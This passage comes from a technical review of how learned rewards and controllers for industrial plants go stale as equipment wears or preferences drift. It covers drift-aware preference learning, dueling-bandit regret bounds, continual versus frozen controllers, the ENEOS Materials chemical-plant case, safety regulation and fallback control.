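The gain was smaller when preferences shifted gradually. Son and colleagues blended survey answers from the United States step by step into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO reached an accuracy above 60%, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. When preferences did not change, the two methods performed equally well. In a smaller synthetic test, a sliding window eventually matched NS-DPO's discounting but needed more training steps.

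They also proved a bound on how far the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible. The bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, and grows with the square root of the total drift. Standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when there is no drift. With drift, halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times, even if the total drift stays the same.

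In these experiments, only preferences drifted. The same loss could be used to fit a plant's reward, but neither discounting nor recalibration can make up for a missing input such as vibration.

### Restarting after a sudden change

Windows and discounting suit gradual wear better than a sudden fault. Suppose a bearing fails and the share of comparisons favoring fast running drops at once from 62% to 27%. After 27 new comparisons, the average over a window of 79 is 50%, which is 23 points too high. Discounting at 0.975 gives about 45%.

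If a monitor has raised an alarm by then, engineers can discard all data from before the fault and fit only the 27 new answers. Their estimate has a typical error of about 9 points, all from noise. If the alarm was false, they would be discarding valid comparisons, so it makes sense to archive old data instead of deleting it.

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) builds restarts into a dueling-bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses two options to compare. The algorithm keeps a list of good options and removes one when another has beaten it by a clear enough margin. When the list is empty, the algorithm restarts with every option. A rejected option may later become the best, so the algorithm also briefly retries rejected options at random times.

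Changes among poor options do not weaken ANACONDA's guarantee. In one example from the paper, two inferior options swap places after every comparison while a third beats both. Each swap counts as a change under earlier guarantees but not under ANACONDA's, because the best option stays the same. ANACONDA's guarantee assumes that, at every step, some option beats all the others.

*PREFER* (2026), which adapts summaries of reviews to a reader's interests, simulated a reader whose interest moved gradually from one aspect to another. Two versions of the system both followed with a lag, but the one that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better. On a plant, such random trials mean running settings that operators have already rejected, much as the test for a stale reward needs the pump to run slowly now and then.

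### Limits on tracking changing preferences

Researchers use regret to measure how well a dueling-bandit algorithm keeps up with drift. The regret of one comparison is the best option's average chance of beating the two options compared, minus 0.5. On the worn pump, slow running beats fast 73% of the time, so comparing two fast runs has a regret of 0.23, and comparing a fast run with a slow one has a regret of 0.115.

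Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, found how total regret grows over T comparisons of K options. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is:

sudden changes: √(S · K · T)

gradual changes: V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

S is the number of changes, and V is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any pair's winning probability. Saha and Gupta also proved matching lower bounds, so no algorithm can improve on these rates in the worst case.

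Dividing by T gives the average regret per comparison, which is √(K · S/T) for sudden changes and (K · V/T)^(1/3) for gradual ones. If the plant has one fault per hundred comparisons, or drifts at a steady rate, these averages stay constant however long it runs. Continual feedback can then limit the average regret but never bring it to zero. Halving the average regret takes four times as many comparisons per fault, or eight times as many per unit of gradual drift. The sliding window's error follows the same cube-root law, so halving it also took eight times as many comparisons.

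Saha and Gupta's algorithm needs S, the number of changes, in advance to reach the rate for sudden changes. Otherwise its regret bound is S · √(K · T), so four changes multiply the bound by four instead of two. ANACONDA removes this requirement. Both results apply to a fixed list of options, such as ten candidate controllers, not to every policy a neural network could represent.

### Forgetting only what has changed

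Operators' preferences about temperature and power don't change when the pump's bearings wear. But a window or discount on past feedback weakens the evidence about those preferences as quickly as it weakens the evidence about running the pump fast.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, address this problem in a system that picks one of several language-model answers for each user. The system predicts the user's score from a list of features g, and tracks how uncertain it is about each combination of features. In standard methods, this uncertainty only shrinks as data arrive, so the system stops exploring even where a preference has changed. PEARL raises it again when a prediction misses by more than that user's recent average:

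uncertainty matrix ← uncertainty matrix + η · (prediction error)² · g gᵀ

Here η sets the strength of the correction, and g gᵀ confines it to the combination of features that produced the error. The system then explores more along that combination and keeps the rest of what it has learned. A cap prevents the uncertainty from exceeding its starting value.

PEARL was tested on ratings from 1,500 real people, with artificial shifts in some users' preferences. It scored 3 to 10 percentage points higher than methods that use windows or discounting. A model that stopped learning before the shift scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 from picking answers at random. Users scored one answer at a time, so a version for plants would have to work with comparisons instead.

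Engineers can also keep old data useful by making the changing condition an input to the reward or the tuning method. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* did this with outdoor temperature. Bayesian optimisation fits a probabilistic model of how performance depends on a controller's settings, then uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next settings to try. The preferential version learns from comparisons instead of measured performance.

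The study tuned two settings of a simulated building's heating controller. One was the lowest acceptable daytime temperature, between 20 and 26 °C. The other was the energy price above which that limit dropped to 20 °C. At the end of each day, a simulated occupant chose whichever it preferred, that day or the day before. The algorithm learned how the value of the settings depended on the average outdoor temperature, then picked settings for the next day's weather.

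Over two simulated months, or about 60 comparisons, an occupant who cared only about comfort gained up to 23% in utility relative to the standard controller. Without outdoor temperature as an input, the method did worse than the standard controller in several of its eight runs. For an occupant who cared only about energy costs, the method saved up to 18.6% with or without that input, because the cheapest settings were the same in any weather. Adding a condition such as outdoor temperature as an input helps only if that condition changes which settings are best.

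The simulation used formulas in place of real occupants, and the comfort formula explicitly included the assumption that people accept cooler rooms in cold weather. The simulation also ran only from winter into spring, so it did not test whether last winter's comparisons will still be useful next winter, which is the main expected benefit of this approach.

Time is a poor input. When Son and colleagues added the time step to the language model's prompts, accuracy barely improved. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) explains that each moment occurs only once, whereas an outdoor temperature can return. Vibration can also return to an earlier level when a technician replaces the pump's bearings. Comparisons from before the wear then become correct again, and a reward with vibration as an input can use them immediately.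 An engineer who kept only the last 79 comparisons would have to collect new ones.

### Tuning worn controllers from measured costs

Most research on controllers that adapt to wear uses measured costs, such as tracking error, instead of people's judgements. Stenger and colleagues review 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation on real hardware. They explain that engineers who know roughly how the plant changes can build that knowledge into the model, while others can use a model that ignores time and delete old data through a sliding window or a restart. Their examples include a quadcopter whose controller retunes itself when its dynamics change.

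Brunzema, von Rohr and Trimpe (2022), in *On Controller Tuning with Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, compared two ways of modeling change over time. In the usual approach, predictions gradually return to the assumptions the engineer made before seeing any data, so the algorithm has to search the whole range of settings repeatedly. Brunzema and colleagues instead keep the last estimate and let its variance grow in proportion to its age. They reason that friction from wear builds up and stays, so the most recent estimate remains the best guess.

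They tested both on a simulated cart that balances a pole, and about tripled the friction in the pole's bearing. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 300 steps. Keeping the original controller throughout gave a regret of 164, where regret is the extra cost compared with the best controller at each step.

| Settings tuned | How old data lose influence | Regret | Unstable controllers per run |
|---|---|---|---|
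| Two | Return to initial assumptions | 266 | 11.7 |
| Two | Growing uncertainty | 86 | 2.0 |
| Two | Growing uncertainty, bowl-shaped cost | 20 | 0 |
| Four | Return to initial assumptions | 802 | 17.8 |
| Four | Growing uncertainty | 242 | 4.3 |
| Four, stable range only | Growing uncertainty | 64 | 0 |

With four settings to tune and a wide search range, even the better method did worse than leaving the controller unchanged, because it spent too much of its search on bad values. Restricting the search to values known to be stable fixed this. With two settings, where the better method already beat the original controller, Brunzema and colleagues also built the cost curve's bowl shape, with its single lowest point, into the algorithm. This cut the regret further and prevented unstable controllers. The same precautions would make sense with human comparisons, since bad values have to run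 on the plant before anyone can judge them.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller that learns a dynamics model and receives a known reward. It shows that the model's error has one part due to limited data and another due to drift since the oldest data in use. The model's uncertainty estimate covers only the first part, so a model fitted to years of data can have low estimated uncertainty and still be wrong. A reward fitted to years of comparisons should have the same weakness.

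In simulations of several robots with weakening actuators, both a sliding window and regular restarts outperformed keeping all the data. The team then tested restarts on a real radio-controlled car that had to spin round and park. At full power, the car parked best by sliding into place. After 14 attempts, the experimenters began reducing the maximum throttle, which made sliding impractical. By attempt 30, the controller with restarts could still park, while the one that kept all its data could not.

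Iten and colleagues discarded records of how the car moved, while the goal stayed the same. These results support limiting old data when the dynamics drift, but they don't show how many human comparisons can be discarded without making a learned reward less accurate.

### Operators' time

Collecting a comparison can take much longer in a real building than in a simulator. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues judged each pair of simulator clips in three to five seconds, and each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. In a real building tuned as in the climate study, each comparison would take a day, because the settings have to run before the occupant can judge them.

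In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) consider continuous human supervision too demanding to sustain. Their method collects five or ten minutes of feedback, fits a reward, and continues training without people. This saves time in a video game that doesn't change, but the reward can't follow drift. On a plant, engineers could instead ask for a few comparisons a week during normal operation and more after an alarm.

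### Rare emergencies

At γ = 0.975 and ten comparisons a week, a year-old comparison keeps about two millionths of its weight. If the last cooling failure was a year ago, the reward has in effect lost the information from operators' comparisons about cooling failures. This loss would resemble the reward forgetting Marta and colleagues saw after fine-tuning.

Engineers could discount a comparison only when newer ones arrive from the same operating condition, so that comparisons from the last emergency keep their full weight until the next one. But wear can change the right response to an emergency, so engineers could also simulate emergencies on the worn plant and ask operators to compare the outcomes.

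### Judges whose standards change

Ji and Chen studied feedback from 50 people who adjusted a continuous rating while watching an agent learn three games. The same person often rated similar behaviour very differently. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration early on and later expect results, though lapses of attention could produce the same pattern. Their method therefore compares only moments within the same five seconds, when a person's standard should be roughly constant, and treats small differences in rating as ties.

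Operators of an ageing plant may drift the other way and grow used to poor performance. Comparisons offer some protection, because an operator who has become more tolerant in general can still tell which of two runs is better. But operators may stop noticing a particular fault, such as vibration, and continual feedback would then remove the penalty for that fault from the reward. Mixing recordings of the plant in good condition into each session would help expose this, but judging within short periods, as Ji and Chen do, would not.

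Operators may also still be learning how a changed plant behaves. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulated demonstrators who were learning a small grid world while an algorithm tried to infer which of 25 possible rewards they were pursuing. When the algorithm assumed that they already knew the task, early demonstrations misled it most, and even after 181 demonstrations it gave the true reward little more than its initial 4% probability.

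Modelling how people learn fixed much of the problem, even when the model got details wrong. With such a model, a learner's behaviour sometimes revealed more than an expert's would, because the way people change their minds after seeing an outcome shows what they wanted. These results come from demonstrations rather than comparisons, but they suggest letting operators practise after a retrofit before using their answers.

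### Faulty and malicious feedback

Forgetting old data gives each new answer more weight, including false ones. Eight false answers can shift the average of 79 answers by ten percentage points, but the average of 2,133 by less than half a point.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time:

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.05

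No answer can then have a predicted probability below 5%, so a single mistake adds at most 3.0 to the loss. Under the ordinary model, a mistake on a pair whose rewards differ by 10 adds about 10.

This does little against someone who consistently gives false answers, for instance to make the controller favour an easier shift. Saha and Gupta prove a guarantee for preferences that an adversary chooses, but they treat those preferences as the ones to satisfy. Ji and Chen's approach is more useful because they train a separate reward for each person and combine the predictions, which reduces the influence of any one judge. However, they had 50 judges, while a plant may have only three or four operators, and two who agree to mislead the system could outvote or tie with the rest.

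## Which approach suits wear, a retrofit or new operating conditions?

Whether to use drift monitoring, recalibration or continual feedback depends on how much warning engineers get and on whether the equipment, the readings or people's priorities have changed. Most plants will need a mixture, because monitoring can detect an outdated reward but not correct it.

The numbers in the table come from the worked examples and simulations described earlier, so they are starting points for planning, not field results.

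| Change | Known in advance | First step | Suitable approach | Rough number of comparisons | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wear | Which parts wear, but not when it will matter | Log wear readings such as vibration | Drift monitoring, then recalibration; continual feedback if no sensor records the wear | Ten a week; 45–96 to notice agreement falling from 85% to 70% | A late alarm, or operators who get used to the fault |
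| Sudden fault | Possible faults, but no date | Switch to a fallback controller and check the sensors | Repair the equipment; recalibrate if the plant must run damaged | None after a full repair; otherwise about 50 per missing penalty | Retraining the controller on a stale reward |
| Planned retrofit | The date and the design | Test the reward on simulated runs before restart | Keep, recalibrate or replace the reward, depending on the test | 43 for the test; hundreds for a correction; about 2,000 for a new reward | A simulator that leaves out what operators would dislike |
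| Replaced sensor | The date and both sensors | Run the sensors side by side | Recalibrate the readings | None | Differences outside the range tested |
| Recurring change of conditions | The rough timing | Check whether old comparisons cover the condition | Make the condition an input and keep the old comparisons | About 60 to tune two settings | Wear since the condition last occurred |
| Changed priorities | Sometimes a date, such as a new tariff | Ask people to judge old recordings again | Recalibrate; use continual feedback if priorities keep moving | About 25 to confirm; 20–400 to adjust | Mistaking a change in the plant for a change of mind |

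### The reasoning behind each row

Slow wear doesn't happen on a particular date, so engineers have to keep monitoring even while nothing is wrong. A wear reading can greatly reduce the later work. On the worn pump, a correctly fitted vibration penalty stays right as the vibration grows, provided that operators' dislike of it grows in proportion, so one recalibration may be enough. Without a wear reading, continual feedback can track only the average effect of the wear, and at ten comparisons a week it lags by about four weeks.

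After a sudden fault, the plant's alarms usually sound long before comparisons could reveal a stale reward, so engineers should deal with the equipment first. A full repair restores the plant that people originally judged, which makes the old reward valid again. Automatic retraining is risky at this point because it may start before anyone has checked the reward.

A retrofit has a known date, so engineers can test the reward before restart instead of waiting perhaps ten weeks for an alarm. The 43-comparison test takes less than an hour of judging if operators spend a minute on each pair of simulated runs, though the answers should come from several people. The runs must include behaviour that only the new equipment allows, such as a larger pump cooling water below its target. Otherwise the reward could pass without being tested in the situations most likely to reveal its errors. The test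 is worth repeating on recordings from the plant in the first month after restart, because no simulator reproduces everything operators notice.

Replacing a sensor leaves people's preferences alone, so side-by-side readings solve the problem without new comparisons.

Seasons recur and plants return to raw materials they have used before, so it is better to keep old comparisons and add an input such as outdoor temperature to the reward model than to give those comparisons less weight.

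When priorities change, the work needed to update the reward depends on its form. If the electricity price doubles and the reward has an explicit weight on power, an engineer can double that weight without asking people for new judgments. A neural network reward has no such weight, so it needs fine-tuning on new comparisons. In either case, first asking people to judge old recordings again helps avoid mistaking a fault in the plant for a change in their preferences.

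A maintenance shutdown often brings several of these changes at once. When it does, engineers should correct the readings, then test the reward on the altered plant, and finally adjust for new priorities.

### Should a deployed controller keep learning?

A controller can become outdated as the plant changes, even if its reward is still valid. Researchers disagree about whether the controller should keep learning while it runs real equipment.

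Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a controller should keep learning after deployment if it still receives a reliable reward and its surroundings are too complex to master beforehand. They list ageing hardware and changing goals among the reasons training can never be finished.

Their experiment, Rusting Pendulum, uses a simulated rod hinged at one end. The controller applies torque to swing the rod upright and hold it there, and receives this reward at each step:

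r = −(θ² + 0.1 ω² + 0.001 A²)

Here θ is the angle from upright, ω is the speed of rotation and A is the torque. Friction in the hinge grows slowly at first and then faster, as if the joint were rusting. One controller kept learning for 250,000 steps without a reset. Every 30,000 steps, the team saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further updates.

On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies performed as well as the controller that kept learning, but on the rusting one they got worse as friction rose because they had never learned to apply the stronger torques needed. The same trend appeared across 30 runs. Behdin and colleagues note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

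The reward formula stayed correct throughout the experiment, so only the policy went out of date. If the reward itself is out of date, further learning can do harm. On the pump with the faulty temperature sensor, a controller frozen at fast keeps doing what operators want, while one that keeps learning switches to slow. With worn bearings, both controllers wrongly run the pump fast. Behdin and colleagues restrict their claim to rewards that can be trusted, and they acknowledge that a degrading sensor could corrupt the learning signal. For an ageing plant with a learned reward, the central difficulty is meeting that condition.

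The commercial examples also have much better feedback than a plant does. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. Its developers release an updated model about every two hours. One of these models made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The ride company Lyft learns from the results of matching drivers with riders, and reported more than $30 million in extra annual revenue. Both companies get new feedback from people's behaviour every few moments, and a single bad decision does little harm. A plant might get ten comparisons a week, and a bad decision might ruin a batch or injure someone.

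The case for freezing a policy is that engineers can test it exhaustively, list the ways it fails and establish its limits before using it on the plant. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy either degrades unsafely or depends on people to step in. They have a point, since the tests describe the plant as it was on the day of testing and gradually become less relevant as it wears.

Freezing the controller reduces performance between reviews and relies on somebody noticing when a review is due. With continual learning, the running controller is no longer the version that was tested. Engineers can't fully examine every update, the controller may forget how to handle rare emergencies, and investigators may struggle to establish which version was running when something went wrong.

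For a hazardous plant with a learned reward, a compromise looks better than either approach. Engineers can collect comparisons continually, refit the reward and train candidate controllers in a simulator, but install a new version only after review. If a review takes four weeks, the running controller is always at least four weeks out of date. That delay is tolerable when wear is slow, but a sudden fault calls for a fallback controller. The argument for learning during operation is stronger in a building where fixed temperature limits prevent serious harm.

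### The controller at ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese company that makes synthetic rubber, has used reinforcement learning on a working chemical plant since 2022. The fullest account is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, produced with support from Yokogawa, the controller's supplier. The results come from the companies involved.

The controller runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The team introduced the controller in stages:

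1. They built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller there.
2. Engineers examined its actions and returned it to training if they could not explain them or see a clear energy benefit.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. The controller then operated the valves directly, within rule-based limits.

In its first long test, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Over the following year it handled seasonal temperature swings of about 40 °C and daily changes in the raw material. Steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, with regular shutdowns, and the company had attributed no problems to the model.

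Public accounts of the controller's maintenance don't quite match. Yokogawa (2023) says the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown, and PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), a trade publication, reports that the controller resumed after a shutdown without retraining. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new, more stable version that entered service in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Yokogawa had revised it using ENEOS Materials' analysis of plant data and of the controller's behaviour.

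The accounts are compatible if the new version was an improvement rather than a repair, or if they refer to different shutdowns. The April 2022 revision at least shows that engineers replaced one version with another at a planned shutdown. Control Global gives no schedule for retraining the controller or for checking that its goals are still right.

The case is better evidence about a policy than about a learned reward, because its goals of a steady level, good product and recovered heat are measurable and a worn valve would not change them. A reward fitted to operators' comparisons could contain implicit forecasts, like the penicillin expert's preference for biomass, so it might not stay valid as long.

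More plants may soon face these questions. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of the company's CENTUM plant control system that supports AI control, on sale from 19 November 2026.

### Rules on changing a plant or its controller

In the United States, the main rule for hazardous chemical plants is 29 CFR 1910.119. It applies above set quantities of listed chemicals, and to most processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid. The current text, in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (up to date as of 13 August 2026), requires written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before a change, the employer must consider:

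- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- any revisions to operating procedures
- the time period it needs
- who must authorise it

The employer must also inform and train affected workers before restart. A significant modification needs a safety review before hazardous chemicals enter the process.

A retrofit clearly falls under this rule. A changed reward probably does too, once engineers install a controller trained on it, because a non-binding appendix lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes. Refitting the reward on an office computer does not by itself change the process. Read literally, the appendix would make every update of a continually learning controller a change that needs managing, which is a reason to release new versions in batches.

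The rule can miss two kinds of drift. First, it exempts any "replacement in kind", meaning a part that satisfies the design specification. A new temperature sensor could meet the specification and still read 0.3 °C higher than the old one, enough to shift a learned limit. Second, nobody proposes gradual wear as a change, so it falls under the separate requirements for inspection and maintenance. Those require employers to correct equipment outside acceptable limits, but wear in a pump can make a reward stale while the pump is still within them.

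The European Union's new Machinery Regulation will replace the existing directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. It covers powered assemblies with moving parts, such as robots. The regulation itself, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

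This definition can cover both a changed reward and a changed machine, but its last condition is hard to meet. A new reward that makes a robot arm move faster might meet it if the arm then needed a new protective device. Most refitted rewards would not meet it, and ordinary wear is not a modification.

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it complies with the Act, after any substantial modification (Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*). If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment are exempt. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a change of software architecture, for example, could require a new assessment, as could any change in the system's purpose. A changed reward could therefore require one too, but a new pump could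 do so only if it affected the AI system's compliance or purpose.

For machinery, even that test no longer applies directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for AI in machinery. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It does not have to carry over Article 43, so the Machinery Regulation's narrower definition will probably determine whether changing a robot's reward counts as a substantial modification.

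Many plant controllers may fall outside the high-risk class. Under the 2026 regulation, an AI system intended only to optimise performance does not fulfil a safety function. It can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, so a controller that only raises penicillin output is not automatically exempt.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to late technical standards, only one of which had appeared by then.

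### Running the plant while the reward is in doubt

At ten comparisons a week, the 43-comparison test takes about a month. The plant needs a controller during that time, and the old learned controller may be a poor choice because it was trained on the reward that is now in doubt.

A fallback controller should not depend on the learned reward. It could be a PI controller, a fixed safe setting or manual operation. For the penicillin reactor, the full MPC is an obvious candidate if its slower calculations can finish in time.

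The fallback can go out of date too. A PI controller tuned for the old pump may oscillate with a larger one, and an MPC relies on a plant model that may no longer match the plant. Engineers should test the fallback after every retrofit, and after enough wear to change how the plant responds. If the alarm concerns a sensor, the fallback needs a second instrument or a setting that doesn't depend on that sensor.

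Engineers don't have to be certain that the reward is stale before they switch. On the pump, slow running can serve as the fallback. If the bearings are good, switching from fast to slow loses 0.5 points per step by the operators' judgement. If they are worn, staying at fast loses 1.0. With a probability p that the bearings are worn, the expected losses are:

stay at fast: 1.0 × p

switch to slow: 0.5 × (1 − p)

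Switching is better once p exceeds one-third. If the operators' penalty for vibration were 3 instead of 1.5, staying at fast on a worn pump would lose 2.5, and the threshold would fall to one-sixth. Switching therefore requires less evidence when a wrong reward could do more damage.

Alarms and interlocks, which shut equipment down when it passes a safety limit, have to stay active under either controller. At ENEOS Materials, operators can also stop the learned controller and return to conventional control. The company's Yoshiro Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Interlocks can't replace this fallback, because a pump can vibrate enough to shorten the life of its seals without reaching the level at which an interlock shuts it down.

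When the fallback takes over, it should start from the current valve positions and motor speeds so that the plant doesn't jolt. It should then keep control until a person authorises a switch back, since automatic switching back and forth could disturb the plant more than either controller alone.

In a US plant covered by the process-safety rule, engineers would do well to write the fallback into the operating procedures beforehand, because the rule requires instructions for temporary operations. The rule's appendix in the eCFR also recommends a time limit for temporary changes, which otherwise tend to become permanent. A plant left on its fallback for a year avoids the stale reward but also loses the benefits of the learned controller.

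Before returning to learned control, engineers should confirm that the sensors are accurate, that the old or repaired reward passes a new comparison test, and that any retrained controller behaves well in simulation. Operators can then review the controller's recommendations for a while before it moves the valves again, as they did at ENEOS Materials before the controller first took over.
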